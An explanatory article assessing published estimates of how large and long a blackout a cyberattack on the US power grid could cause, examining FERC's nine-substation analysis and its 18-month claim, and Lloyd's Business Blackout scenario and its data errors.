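# How Large a Blackout Could a Cyberattack on the Power Grid Cause?

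## How blackouts spread and what an outage estimate is made of

A cyberattack on a power grid is an attempt to cut off electricity by tampering with the computers that monitor and control the grid's equipment. Published estimates of how large a blackout it could cause vary widely. At the low end, a city or district loses power for a few hours, as in the outages hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In the middle, *Business Blackout* (2015), from the London insurance market Lloyd's, models an attack that leaves 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC without power, some of them for weeks. At the high end, the whole United States loses power for "at least 18 months, probably longer". The *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (FERC), the federal regulator of interstate transmission, reproduces that claim from a 2014 Wall Street Journal article.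 The claim concerned saboteurs who destroy substations and a transformer manufacturer, so its relevance to cyberattacks depends on whether hackers could do equal damage.

### How the grid works

Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers beside the power plant raise the voltage to as much as 765,000 volts, because high-voltage lines lose less energy as heat. Transmission lines then carry the power over long distances and meet at substations, which hold switches and more transformers. Near a town, transformers lower the voltage again, and a distribution network of smaller lines delivers the power, to most homes at 120 and 240 volts. These figures come from Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints a chapter of the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003.

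Engineers call the grid's generators and high-voltage lines the bulk power system. The National Academies noted in *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) that most outages a typical US customer experiences start further down, in the distribution network, when a tree falls on a wire or a car hits a pole. Those outages stay local, but problems in the bulk system can spread.

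Operators in control centres run the bulk system. They monitor measurements from lines and substations, use software to test the effect of losing any one piece of equipment, and remotely adjust generators and open or close switches. A cyberattack would exploit that remote control. No single centre runs the whole country. The National Academies counted about 2,000 US utilities that own or operate some part of the system, more than 100 balancing authorities, which keep generation equal to demand in their own areas, and 12 reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions. An intruder in one company's network does not automatically control a neighbouring company's equipment. But the companies' lines are connected, so a failure on one company's lines can black out another's customers.

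The contiguous United States has three separate grids, called interconnections. One is the Eastern, one is the Western, and the third covers most of Texas. All the generators within an interconnection turn in step, so in the Eastern Interconnection the current alternates 60 times a second everywhere from Florida to Saskatchewan. Only a few direct-current links join the interconnections, and they carry power without tying the frequencies together. The 2003 blackout hit an area with about a tenth of the Eastern Interconnection's demand and did not affect the other two interconnections. A blackout of the whole country would require a separate collapse in each of the three.

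Two physical facts make a local failure dangerous. First, wires store no electricity, so generators must produce power at the instant customers use it. If generation falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below 60 hertz (cycles per second). Excess generation raises the frequency. A large deviation can set off vibrations that damage turbine blades. Second, operators cannot choose which line power takes. It divides among all the available paths, with more of it on the paths that resist it least. When one line goes out of service, its share moves onto the others at once.

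### From one loss to a blackout

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a hot working day, a 500,000-volt line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego went out of service by accident. FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, reconstructed what followed (FERC and NERC, 2012). The line's power shifted at once to lower-voltage equipment farther north, where three transformers overloaded. Protective relays, the devices that open a circuit when current or voltage leaves a safe range, began to disconnect transformers, lines and generators. Each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining equipment, in a chain that engineers call a cascade.

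Other relays then started load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to bring demand closer to what the grid could supply, but this did not stop the cascade. In the last seconds, a single group of lines carried all the power into the San Diego area, and when the load on them grew too high, an automatic scheme cut the connection. This left San Diego and its neighbours across the Mexican border as an island, a part of the grid supplied only by its own generators. Those generators could not meet the demand, and the island collapsed. The sequence took 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power.

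Islands sometimes survive. In 2003, most of New England separated from the failing grid around it, balanced its own generation with demand, and kept its power.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also happened without an attacker, but it spread differently. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, traces the collapse to voltage that rose too fast. Three groups of generators in Spain, about 2,000 megawatts (MW) in all, disconnected within 20 seconds, and the voltage kept rising, which caused more generators to disconnect. Frequency then fell, the peninsula fell out of sync with the rest of Europe, and the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Load shedding started automatically but was the wrong remedy, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises their voltage. The trade publication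 Digital Substation put the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, which was all of the demand in both countries and more than fifteen times the generation lost in the first three disconnections.

### Why simultaneous losses are different

Planners allow for equipment failures with a rule called N-1. If any one of the grid's N components fails, even the most important, the rest must keep operating within their limits. After a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to readjust the grid so that it could survive another loss.

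An invented example shows the limit of this protection. Suppose four identical lines bring 1,200 MW into a city, 300 MW on each, and each can safely carry 400 MW. If one line fails, the other three carry 400 MW each and the city keeps its power. Operators then start 400 MW of generation inside the city, so the three lines need to bring in only 800 MW. If a second line fails now, the last two carry 400 MW each and the city still has power. But if both lines fail in the same minute, before operators have started any generators, the remaining two must carry 600 MW each, 50% over their limit. Relays disconnect them and the city loses power.

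Engineers write N-k for the loss of k components at once. A few areas prepare for N-2, for instance where two lines share a tower and one lightning strike could take out both. Nobody can check every combination, because a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three. Independent failures seldom coincide, so leaving some combinations unchecked is tolerable for accidents, but an attacker can choose which components to target and try to make them fail at the same time.

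The size of a blackout depends on what fails and on the state of the grid when it fails. On a mild day with light demand, a grid may lose several components and keep running, even though the N-1 standard only requires it to withstand the loss of one. In September 2011, losing a single line was enough to start a cascade because, FERC and NERC found, operators were not running the grid in an N-1 secure state. The same line had dropped out two months earlier without causing a cascade.

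### The five links of an estimate

Any estimate of what a cyberattack could do, whether or not its writers lay it out this way, depends on five links:

1. Sites reached: how many control centres, power plants or substations the attacker can get into and use at the same time.
2. Equipment lost: how much of the equipment at those sites stops working, and whether it is off or broken.
3. Spread: how far the blackout grows beyond those sites through a cascade.
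4. Restoration: how fast customers get their power back.
5. Cost: what the outage does to the economy and to people's lives.

If two analysts differ by a factor of three at each of the five links in the chain, and the links simply multiply, their final estimates differ by a factor of 243. Spread isn't a steady multiplier, though, because its effect depends on how many lines fail at once. In the city with four lines, losing one line cut off nobody, but losing two at once cut off everyone.

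The first three links together give the outage's extent, which is the number of people, or the amount of electricity demand, without power at the worst moment. A "customer" in utility statistics is a meter, which may serve a household, an apartment building or a factory, so analysts usually multiply customers by two or three to estimate people. By that rule, the 2.7 million customers in the 2011 blackout were about 5 to 8 million people. Demand is measured in megawatts (MW), and New York City uses roughly 10,000 MW at its summer peak.

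The fourth link is the outage's duration, which means little without the share of customers who have power back by then. The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout could be described as lasting two days or a week, but neither figure would match what many people experienced. A restoration curve avoids this problem by plotting the share of customers still without power against time.

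Two measures combine extent and duration in one number. Person-days without power are the people affected multiplied by the average number of days each is without it. Unserved energy is the electricity that customers would have used but did not receive. If D(t) is what demand would have been at time t, and s(t) is the share of it still cut off, then

unserved energy = ∫ D(t) · s(t) dt

When demand is constant, this is the area under the restoration curve multiplied by demand. Lloyd's calculated it this way in *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015). Peak demand in the region was about 190,000 MW, which over 30 days comes to 136.8 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours). In the mildest version of the scenario, customers go without 13.5% of that, or 18.5 terawatt-hours, equivalent to a four-day blackout of the whole region. The figure is probably somewhat high, since it assumes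 peak demand at every hour.

Outages that lose the same number of megawatt-hours can do very different harm, so Lloyd's overstated the case when it called that measure "the only meaningful way to compare" their severity. Ten million people without power for one day and one million without it for ten days both come to 10 million person-days, and the unserved energy is also equal if everyone uses the same amount of electricity. In the one-day outage, most of the harm is lost work, stranded travellers and some spoiled food, and hospitals' backup generators may not need refuelling. By the tenth day of the longer outage, those generators have needed repeated fuel deliveries, and water and sewage pumps without backup have been stopped for days. However, help has less far to travel in the smaller outage, where neighbours with power can send fuel and repair crews or take people in.

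The National Academies define a large-area, long-duration outage as a blackout that spans several service areas or states and lasts three days or longer. The San Diego and Iberian blackouts each affected millions of people but were too short to meet this definition, as was the outage caused by the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine.

### Switched off or destroyed

Whether a blackout lasts hours or months depends mostly on the condition of the equipment once the cascade has stopped. Relays disconnect generators and transformers to protect them from damage, so the disconnections that spread a blackout also tend to leave the equipment intact. Crews can then switch it back on in stages, using power from neighbouring grids or, if those are dark too, from generators that can start without an outside supply, which is called a black start. In 2011 the neighbouring grids still had power. The line that failed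 first was back in service after two hours, and San Diego's utility had restored all of its demand after 12 hours, although some generators took as long as 87 hours to return.

Burned or broken equipment takes longer to restore, because someone has to repair it, find a way around it or build a new one. Large power transformers are custom-built and often weigh hundreds of tons. A cyberattack can also leave the heavy equipment working but the computers that control it untrustworthy. Crews may then have to work switches by hand while others rebuild the control systems, which is slower than an ordinary restart but much quicker than waiting for a transformer.

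The published positions differ mainly in what they assume about each of the five links. Those who expect an outage of hours assume that an attacker reaches a few sites and switches equipment off. Lloyd's assumed damage to 50 generators in one region, with enough of the grid intact to restore power to some areas within a day. The 18-month claim assumes that major substations in all three interconnections are destroyed, along with a manufacturer that could have replaced their transformers.

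## The case for a national blackout lasting months

The claim of an 18-month national outage became public on 12 March 2014, when Rebecca Smith reported in the Wall Street Journal on an unpublished FERC analysis from the year before. Smith wrote that saboteurs could black out the United States from coast to coast "for weeks, if not months" by disabling nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a very hot summer day. Four of the nine were in the Eastern Interconnection, three in the Western and two in Texas.

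Nine substations are only about one in 6,000, but there is a reasonable argument that losing them could cause a national blackout. A few substations keep power flowing across whole regions, and the grid has come to depend on them more heavily because new transmission routes are hard to build. Losing one of them removes every line and transformer that meets there, which is already more than the single loss that the N-1 rule covers. Losing three or four at once, at peak demand, could start a cascade that load shedding fails to stop. FERC's modellers found that different sets of nine gave similar results, so the finding did not depend on one particular combination.

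Two further points support the claim that the blackout would last months. The three interconnections have so few links between them that none could do much to help the others recover. And if the attackers destroy the transformers, crews will need replacements to restore the grid, which only a handful of US factories build.

Versions of this view are much older than FERC's analysis. In *Brittle Power*, published in 1982, Amory Lovins argued that a small group could probably cut off electricity to most of the nation. The Congressional EMP Commission studied electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy released when a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground. In 2004 it warned that a pulse could damage equipment over a wide area at once and leave significant parts of the grid out of service for months, or for a year or more. Because a pulse reaches everything beneath it, the commission did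 not have to assume that attackers had picked the right few sites. For the same reason, its conclusion is little evidence of what attackers could do if they could reach only a few sites.

Joe Weiss, a cybersecurity consultant, told Utility Dive that a "sophisticated, targeted cyberattack" could knock out large portions of the US grid for 9 to 18 months. The article gives no calculation behind the figure.

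### Where the numbers come from

FERC's analysis is the only one of these that outsiders can trace through documents. After the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Electric Grid Reliability* (2014), Senator Lisa Murkowski sent FERC 44 questions about the Journal article, and the answers link most of Smith's figures to a document.

The "study" consists of two slide presentations and a supporting summary, which FERC listed in its *Attachment Question 1*. Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, ordered the work in early 2013. On 20 March, in a meeting of about half an hour, staff engineers showed him the first presentation, on the critical points in each interconnection. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), he then made further requests, including one for scenarios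 that would make the national grid collapse. The engineers answered with the second presentation on 12 April. They were looking for combinations of losses that would bring the grid down, which is a different task from estimating how likely anyone is to carry out such an attack.

In FERC's *Attachment Question 2*, the commission listed the documents that bear on each of Smith's claims:

| Claim in the article | FERC documents that bear on it |
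|---|---|
| FERC used software to model the loss of important substations | First presentation; Wellinghoff's talk to utility executives |
| As few as nine losses, split four, three and two, could black out all three interconnections | Second presentation; Wellinghoff's talk; May 2013 summary |
| Different sets of nine gave similar results | Second presentation; May 2013 summary; internal email |
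| Losing nine could bring darkness "for weeks, if not months" | Second presentation; Wellinghoff's talk; May 2013 summary; internal email |
| The blackout could be very long because big transformers are hard to replace | Internal email |
| The grid would be down for at least 18 months | Internal email |

The count of nine came from a power-flow model, which calculates how much power each line carries for a given pattern of generation and demand. Such a model can show that certain losses would overload the remaining lines, but it can't estimate how long a blackout would last because it doesn't include repair crews or transformer factories. Someone has to estimate the duration separately, and it is hard to tell whether the engineers did. FERC listed four documents for the "weeks, if not months" sentence, but that sentence also contains the count of nine, and some or all of the documents may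 support only the count.

The evidence for the 18-month figure is much weaker. The figure comes from an email that Leonard Tao, FERC's director of external affairs, wrote on 25 June 2013 to help Wellinghoff prepare for a meeting with national security staff at the White House. FERC told the Senate in its *First Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that Tao had not seen the study when he wrote the email and had based it entirely on conversations with Wellinghoff. Tao, an attorney, told Smith before publication that he had no expertise in grid engineering and no informed opinion about the effect of losing specific substations.

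So the 18-month figure is probably Wellinghoff's own view, worded by a press officer. He may have had good grounds for it. He told the inspectors that he had ordered the modelling to check two earlier reports, by government auditors in 1981 and the National Academy of Sciences in 2012, and that it had confirmed their finding that attacks on a few locations could significantly affect the grid. But that finding concerns how much of the grid an attack could affect, and FERC pointed to no calculation of the 18 months.

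Tao also assumed the loss of a transformer manufacturer, but other factories would remain. *Physical Attack on the Power Grid* (2015) is a working draft from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a federal project that compares major hazards. It counted five US plants whose operators said they could build transformers for 345,000 volts or more, though it was unclear how many each plant had built.

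Some of this got lost as the story spread. KTOO's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid* (2014) kept to "weeks, if not months". Utility Dive presented a line from a briefing email as a finding by the regulator when it attributed the prediction of blackouts lasting 18 months or more to "leaked excerpts from a FERC report".

### What the modelling assumed

Outside engineers cannot rerun the model because FERC left its description of the method, software and assumptions out of its public answers and sent it to the Senate separately. The team considered no other analytical approach, and only FERC staff and one FERC contractor took part. The three people who led the work were electrical engineers with decades of experience in the industry, but it had no outside review. Smith reported that some unnamed experts had seen similar results from simulations widely used in the industry,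 and that some federal officials, also unnamed, thought the conclusions might overstate the danger.

The best public account of the assumptions is a by-product of a dispute over secrecy. In April 2014 the Inspector General warned that the material might need to be classified. That August, officials at the Department of Energy decided that it did not, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later quoted their reasons. To reach its results, they wrote, the analysis assumed three things:

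- the power stations involved were running at peak capability
- every safety system designed to prevent such a collapse failed
- each substation was a complete loss, with no way to rebuild it.

The officials concluded that even under these "highly unlikely assumptions", the interconnections would break up into islands that still had power, "not total loss of power". The Inspector General judged that FERC's staff and the classifiers had together discredited the analysis.

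If the officials described the model correctly, it does not support the prediction of a nationwide blackout, and their description is the most damaging published criticism of it. But they were deciding whether disclosure would harm national security, not reviewing the engineering. They also relied partly on what FERC's staff told them, and the Inspector General found that officials were reluctant to classify the analysis because that would make it harder for utilities to see. The officials did not estimate how many people would lose power if the grid broke into islands. An island may keep its power, as most of New England did in 2003, or collapse, as San Diego's did in 2011, so the total without power could be a few million or a hundred million.

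Wellinghoff's description of the slides was milder than Tao's email. He told the inspectors that the slides showed "sections of the grid would black out" if attackers destroyed a number of pieces of equipment.

The industry rejected the finding more bluntly. "They don't know what they're talking about," said Tom Fanning, chief executive of the utility Southern Company and chairman of the council through which the industry works with the government on grid security. According to Utility Dive, he argued that generation and transmission change constantly, so no one group of substations stays critical for long. This is a fair objection to any fixed list of targets, but a weaker one to the finding that many different sets of nine substations would suffice. The grid could then be fragile every summer even if the critical substations changed from year to year, although an attacker would still have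 to know which set was critical on the day of the attack.

In April 2013, days after FERC's team finished its slides, gunmen shot 17 large transformers at a California substation over 19 minutes. Operators rerouted power and no customer lost service. Gerry Cauley, then head of NERC, cited this to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources as an example of the grid's resilience. An attack on one substation in April tests the grid far less than attacks on several at the summer peak, so the 2013 attack is only weak evidence against the nine-substation claim. It does count against the idea that serious damage to a large substation is enough by itself to cause a blackout.

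### What a cyberattack would have to add

FERC's analysis was about physical destruction. Unlike saboteurs, hackers would not need a team on the ground at each of the nine substations, which are spread over three interconnections. They would still need working access to all nine at the same time, on a day of high demand. If the classifiers were right that the collapse also depends on safety systems failing, the hackers would have to defeat those too, which would probably mean reaching many more systems than the nine substations.

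The bigger gap is in how long the blackout would last. If an intruder only switches equipment off, crews may be able to restore power within hours, as they did after the 2011 San Diego blackout. A cyberattack could cause the months-long blackout in the FERC scenario only if it did lasting damage to heavy equipment at most of the sites, or if something else kept the grid from restarting. The 18-month version also assumes that a transformer factory is destroyed. A hacker might halt production at a factory but would find it much harder to destroy one.

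Popik (2020), writing for the advocacy group Resilient Societies, describes how a restart could go wrong even without many ruined transformers. In the scenario, a cascading failure cuts power to 50 million people between Boston and northern Virginia at four in the afternoon. Every nuclear plant in the area shuts down within two minutes and stays off for the whole outage, because federal rules require a stable grid before such plants can run. By midnight, operators have probably lost remote control of the roughly half of substations that have eight hours of backup power or less.

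These problems would slow any restart, and a cyberattack that had also corrupted the control systems would make them worse. But Popik's blackout covers one region, with working grids on its borders. The 2003 blackout hit an area with about as many people, and restoring power there took days. A blackout lasting months would require some further failure. For it to become national, the rest of the Eastern Interconnection would have to collapse too, along with the Western and Texas grids.

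### How officials treated the claim

FERC criticized the newspaper for printing the analysis but did not publicly disown the analysis itself. Cheryl LaFleur, the acting chairman, said on the day of publication that the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility" and gave attackers a roadmap, Courthouse News reported. This suggests that FERC took the modelling seriously, though an agency might object to such a leak even if the numbers were wrong.

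Before the article appeared, FERC had acted on the more modest claim that some sites matter far more than others. On 7 March 2014, it gave NERC 90 days to write mandatory standards for physical security. Owners would have to identify any facility whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade, and then plan how to protect it. FERC expected the number of such facilities to be relatively small. Wellinghoff, who had left the agency by then, said it was probably fewer than 100 substations and thought that protecting them would not be very difficult or expensive. John Norris, a sitting commissioner, warned that the industry might spend billions of dollars on barriers and pass the cost on to customers.

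The 2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment left out of its comparison of hazards an outage of six months or more across all or nearly all of the contiguous United States, because experts disagreed about how realistic this was. Its best estimate for a physical attack was a three-hour outage for a metropolitan area of about 2.1 million people. Its high estimate was 50 million people without power for one day, the impact it used for the 2003 blackout.

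The team's high estimate, which leaves out a national blackout, is 50 million person-days without power. If roughly 320 million people went without power for the full 18 months of Tao's email, the total would be about 175 billion, or 3,500 times as much. Even a small chance of an outage that size could therefore outweigh everything the team counted. The team made no finding on whether a national blackout was feasible. It wrote that there was great uncertainty about whether attackers could sabotage critical substations in several interconnections at once, and about how many they would need to hit. It said that to settle the matter, analysts would need data from the grid's owners on which assets are critical, and tests of how the grid holds up without them.

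## The case for a regional blackout lasting weeks: Lloyd's Business Blackout

Lloyd's published *Business Blackout* in July 2015, a few months before hackers first cut off electricity in Ukraine. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies built the scenario and refined it with a panel of 30 specialists in security, power generation, government and insurance. The blackout covers one region for a few weeks, so the attackers have much less to do than in the national scenario. The team also published far more of its method than FERC did, including tables of the outage records it used, so outsiders can check many of the steps.

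Lloyd's called the scenario a hypothetical stress test and wrote that it "does not predict any catastrophes". In a stress test, an insurer estimates what it would have to pay if a particular disaster happened. The disaster must be possible but need not be likely, and Lloyd's described this one as "improbable, but not impossible".

The team designed the attack with insurers' needs in mind. It wanted to study losses that private insurers would bear, so it avoided an event that the US government's terrorism insurance programme would pay for. It also included fires and explosions, because ordinary property policies cover those and a claim would be more likely to succeed. Choosing the physical damage partly for its effect on insurance claims limits what the scenario can show about the grid.

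### Three versions of the blackout

On a July day, the attack damages 50 generators in rapid succession. Power fails across 15 states and Washington DC, an area with 93 million people and 32% of the country's economic output. Roughly half the area gets power back within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, and places with high demand have rolling blackouts for longer. Lloyd's put the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario.

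The team called this standard version S1. In S2 the same number of generators suffer worse damage, and in X1 the attack damages 100.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Damage to each, as a share of its value | about 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Average time a damaged generator is out of service | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Time until 90% of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
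| Average time without power | 3.78 days | 8.08 days | 13.83 days |
| Person-days without power | 350 million | 750 million | 1.29 billion |

Even S1, which affects 93 million people, causes seven times the 50 million person-days in the Strategic National Risk Assessment's high estimate for a physical attack. X1 still causes less than a hundredth of the 175 billion person-days that would result from an 18-month national blackout.

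Business Blackout includes a restoration curve for each version of its scenario, something few writers on this subject provide. In S1, half the population is still without power after two days, a quarter after seven and a tenth after fourteen. The curve covers the region as a whole and does not show which places would get power back first.

### Why undamaged plants stay offline

Generators untouched by the attack also disconnect as the grid becomes unstable. Their owners would normally restart them as soon as the grid could take them, but Lloyd's assumed they would wait because nobody would yet know what had wrecked the other generators. An owner who reconnected too early might lose an undamaged generator for months, whereas waiting would cost only the revenue from unsold power.

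This caution stretches the blackout to weeks. Repairs cannot explain its length, because the damaged generators stay out of service long after customers have power again. In S1 and S2, the attack removes about 18,000 MW, or 9% of the region's peak demand of 194,000 MW. If every other plant came back, the region could meet roughly nine-tenths of peak demand without any repairs, and more with imports and spare plants.

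The reasoning is plausible, but the number of weeks is a guess. Lloyd's gave no estimate of how long engineers would need to inspect a plant and declare it safe. The average time without power is more than twice as long in S2 as in S1, although the attack damages the same number of generators. The damage to each is somewhat worse in S2, but that should make little difference to the plants that escaped damage. Plant owners would also face heavy political pressure to reconnect while millions of people had no air conditioning in July. If investigators found the cause in two days, the blackout might end much as an accidental one does. If they found malware at plants across the region and couldn't tell which plants were clean, the blackout could last longer than in S1.

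### How much electricity goes undelivered

For S1, the appendix's figure of 18.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of unserved energy assumes peak demand around the clock. Lloyd's also calculated the loss at average demand, which is little more than half the peak, and got 9.9 TWh. It wrote that the true figure would be somewhere between the two.

The main report has different figures for S1: 9.9 TWh at peak demand and 7.2 TWh at average demand. This looks like a misprint for 17.2 and 9.9. Over 3.78 days, the region would use 17.2 TWh at the 190,000 MW peak that the team used for this calculation, and 9.9 TWh at its average consumption. For S2 and X1, the two documents agree on the energy lost at average demand (21.0 and 36.0 TWh), but the appendix's figures for peak demand are about 7% higher. In the appendix, the team treated the S1 blackout as 13.5% of a 30-day month, although 3.78 days is only 12.6%,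 and it overstated the other two versions similarly. The team based its estimate of direct business losses on the correct 9.9 TWh, so the misprint did not affect that estimate.

A larger error is in the customer count. The appendix lists 515 million customers in a region of 93 million people. Dividing by twelve gives 43 million, a plausible number of electricity meters, so the team probably added up twelve monthly counts. The S1 total of 1,948 thousand customer-days without power repeats this error and also uses thousands where it should use millions. With 43 million meters and an average of 3.78 days, the total should be about 162 million customer-days.

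### Where the 93 million comes from

Business Blackout chose New York City and Washington DC as the attackers' main targets. It then added up the populations of the two reliability regions that contain those cities, which came to 29.5% of the US population, or roughly 93 million people in 2013. A reliability region is an area in which a regional council oversees the reliability of the bulk power system. In the scenario, the blackout affects everyone in the two regions and nobody outside them.

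Lloyd's published no power-flow calculation to support this scenario. The simulations it mentioned estimated how many generators the attackers might be able to damage, and the team never specified which 50 would fail. A power-flow calculation requires the location of each lost generator, because that determines which lines have to carry the replacement power.

The edge of a reliability region is an administrative boundary that power lines cross. Both regions belong to the Eastern Interconnection, along with much of the South and Midwest. A real cascade might spare part of the area, as the 2003 cascade spared most of New England, or it might spread into states that Lloyd's left untouched. In X1, twice as many generators fail but the blackout has the same borders, so the team evidently fixed its extent in advance.

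Lloyd's also assumed the size of the initial loss. It wrote that cascading blackouts across a region require a sudden loss of at least 10% of generating capacity at peak demand, which it put at more than 18,000 MW. It cited no study for the threshold, and 10% of 194,000 MW is 19,400 MW. Losing 18,000 MW would take 50 generators averaging 360 MW each, out of the 676 in the two regions with capacities above 100 MW.

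The 10% threshold is doubtful as a general rule. The collapse in Spain and Portugal began with the loss of about 2,000 MW, roughly 6% of the two countries' demand at the time, and the 2011 San Diego blackout began with the loss of a single line. But the Eastern Interconnection might survive a loss of 18,000 MW. If the area blacked out in 2003 had about a tenth of the interconnection's demand, total demand is around 600,000 MW, and the loss would be only 3% of it. Generators elsewhere would automatically make up part of the shortfall, and load shedding could cover more. Whether the lines into the Northeast could carry the extra power depends on which generators had failed and what else was out of service that day.

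The 93 million figure is therefore the population of the area Lloyd's chose to study. It may be a reasonable size for a very bad regional blackout, but the scenario isn't evidence that damaging 50 generators would cause one.

### What limits the attackers

Lloyd's was more careful about what attackers could do and warned insurers not to treat the threat as unlimited. Power companies run different combinations of equipment and software, so a method that works at one plant will fail at many others. The team therefore assumed only 10% of generators were vulnerable, or 20% in X1.

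Those percentages were not based on a survey. Lloyd's main evidence that hackers could damage a generator came from tests by Idaho National Laboratory in 2007. In those tests, the generator suffered serious damage when its protective equipment failed or had been compromised, and none when that equipment worked.

The attackers would also have to damage the generators within a short time. If generators broke down one after another over several days, operators would notice the pattern after two or three and take the rest safely offline. Lloyd's also thought it difficult to destroy large numbers of generators completely through software, and expected most of the damaged ones to be repairable. To black out the whole country, the attackers would have to repeat their effort in six other reliability regions.

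Such an attack would take a skilled team many months and millions of dollars, and the team would have to avoid detection throughout. Lloyd's considered criminals unlikely attackers because they could make money more easily elsewhere, and activists unlikely because they lacked the resources. State-sponsored teams had the means, but their governments had strong reasons to fear American retaliation.

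Lloyd's stated these limits as numbers, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see the effect. At 10%, the attackers have about 68 of the 676 generators to choose from, and they need 50 of ordinary size. At 5% they have only 34, which would have to average about 530 MW each to reach the 18,000 MW loss that Lloyd's thought necessary. A modest change in one assumption could therefore leave the attackers short.

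### Errors in the outage statistics

Lloyd's (2015) also said in its press release that attacks of this class fall "well within the benchmark return period of 1:200 years" that insurers must be able to withstand. A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, so a 1-in-200-year event has a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year.

To gauge how severe a rare outage could be, the Cambridge team analysed 1,102 disturbances that US utilities had reported to the government between 2002 and 2014, and ranked them by the amount of power lost. The largest was a thunderstorm on 24 July 2012, which was recorded as cutting off 330,000 MW and 153 million customers. Those figures cannot be right, because the storm was in one of the scenario's two regions, which together have 93 million people and a peak demand of 194,000 MW.

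The appendix has the number of customers in the column for megawatts, as a private compilation of the same federal records by Secure the Grid shows. The compilation lists a storm in northern Illinois on that date, with the same duration of 14 and a half hours, that cut off 330,000 customers. The megawatts are unknown.

| Storm in July 2012 | MW in Lloyd's appendix | Customers in Lloyd's appendix | MW in Secure the Grid | Customers in Secure the Grid |
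|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July, northern Illinois | 330,000 | 153,450,000 | unknown | 330,000 |
| 1 July, Illinois | 320,000 | 148,800,000 | unknown | 320,000 |
| 18 July, northern Illinois | 181,000 | 84,165,000 | unknown | 181,000 |
| 18 July, Ohio, Kentucky and Indiana | 103,000 | 480 | 480 | 103,000 |
| 21 July, Texas | 70,000 | 220 | 220 | 70,000 |

Where a record had no customer count, the team estimated one by multiplying the megawatts by 465. For the first three storms, the number it multiplied was already a customer count, so the estimate for a storm in Illinois was 153 million customers instead of 330,000. By the team's ratio, 330,000 customers would use about 710 MW.

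The ten largest losses in the appendix all come from July 2012 and match customer counts in Secure the Grid's list. The error of listing customers as megawatts seems to be confined to that month, because an August storm that cut off 325,000 customers would otherwise rank second. It may have started in the government's own file. The Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019) lists a winter storm in the Carolinas with 133,200 under megawatts and the customers unknown, which is probably the same mistake. However, the entries for spring 2012 are in the right columns in *Electric Power Monthly* (2012), published by the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). The Cambridge team had cleaned the data to remove "nonsensical values" but missed the July entries.

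The team fitted curves to the records to estimate the size of rarer outages. It wrote that the losses in S1, S2 and X1 roughly correspond to those from accidents or weather with annual probabilities of 1 in 50, 1 in 100 and 1 in 200.

| Return period | Fitted power loss | Fitted duration | Fitted unserved energy | Matching version and its unserved energy at peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 334,000 MW | 31 days | 45 TWh | S1, 18.5 TWh |
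| 1 in 100 | 382,000 MW | 34 days | 89 TWh | S2, 39.5 TWh |
| 1 in 200 | 431,000 MW | 37 days | 178 TWh | X1, 67.7 TWh |

The fitted 1-in-200 power loss is more than twice the peak demand of the two regions. Without the July 2012 errors it would be far smaller, because no other record in the database exceeds 67,000 MW. Calculating how much smaller would require refitting the curve to all the corrected records, but a rough check shows that the errors distort it badly. The fitted loss grows by about 48,000 MW each time the return period doubles. If the same pattern holds for smaller losses, a blackout of 62,000 MW, the size of the one in 2003, should happen about once a year, but the 13 years of records contain only one.

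The swapped columns also distort the energy figures. Seven of the ten largest energy losses in the appendix are July 2012 storms, led by the Illinois storm of 1 July with 16 TWh. The appendix prints this as 16 million gigawatt-hours, but the unit should be megawatt-hours. With the columns corrected, the loss from that storm is about 0.03 TWh. The largest credible entry is Hurricane Ike in Texas in 2008, at 3.7 TWh. Even this is probably too high, because the team multiplied the full power loss by all 19 days, as if nobody got power back until the end.

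Swapping the columns did not affect the durations, but the 37-day figure is still weak evidence of how long a blackout of a whole region would last. The longest outages in the records were mostly small. The longest, after a wildfire in October 2003, lasted 23 days and involved 232 MW. Two of the ten longest were fuel shortages, which a utility can report without cutting anyone off. For example, Secure the Grid's list includes a 2012 fuel shortage in Texas with 1,231 MW and no customers affected.

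### What remains of the 1-in-200 claim

Each version of the scenario loses only about 40% as much energy as the fitted outage the team matched it to. On the fitted curve, the energy lost doubles when the return period doubles. If that also holds for return periods under 50 years, an outage as large as S1 would occur about every 21 years and one as large as X1 about every 76 years. These return periods may be why Lloyd's wrote "well within", but the curve can't support that claim because it depends on thunderstorms that the appendix overstates several hundredfold.

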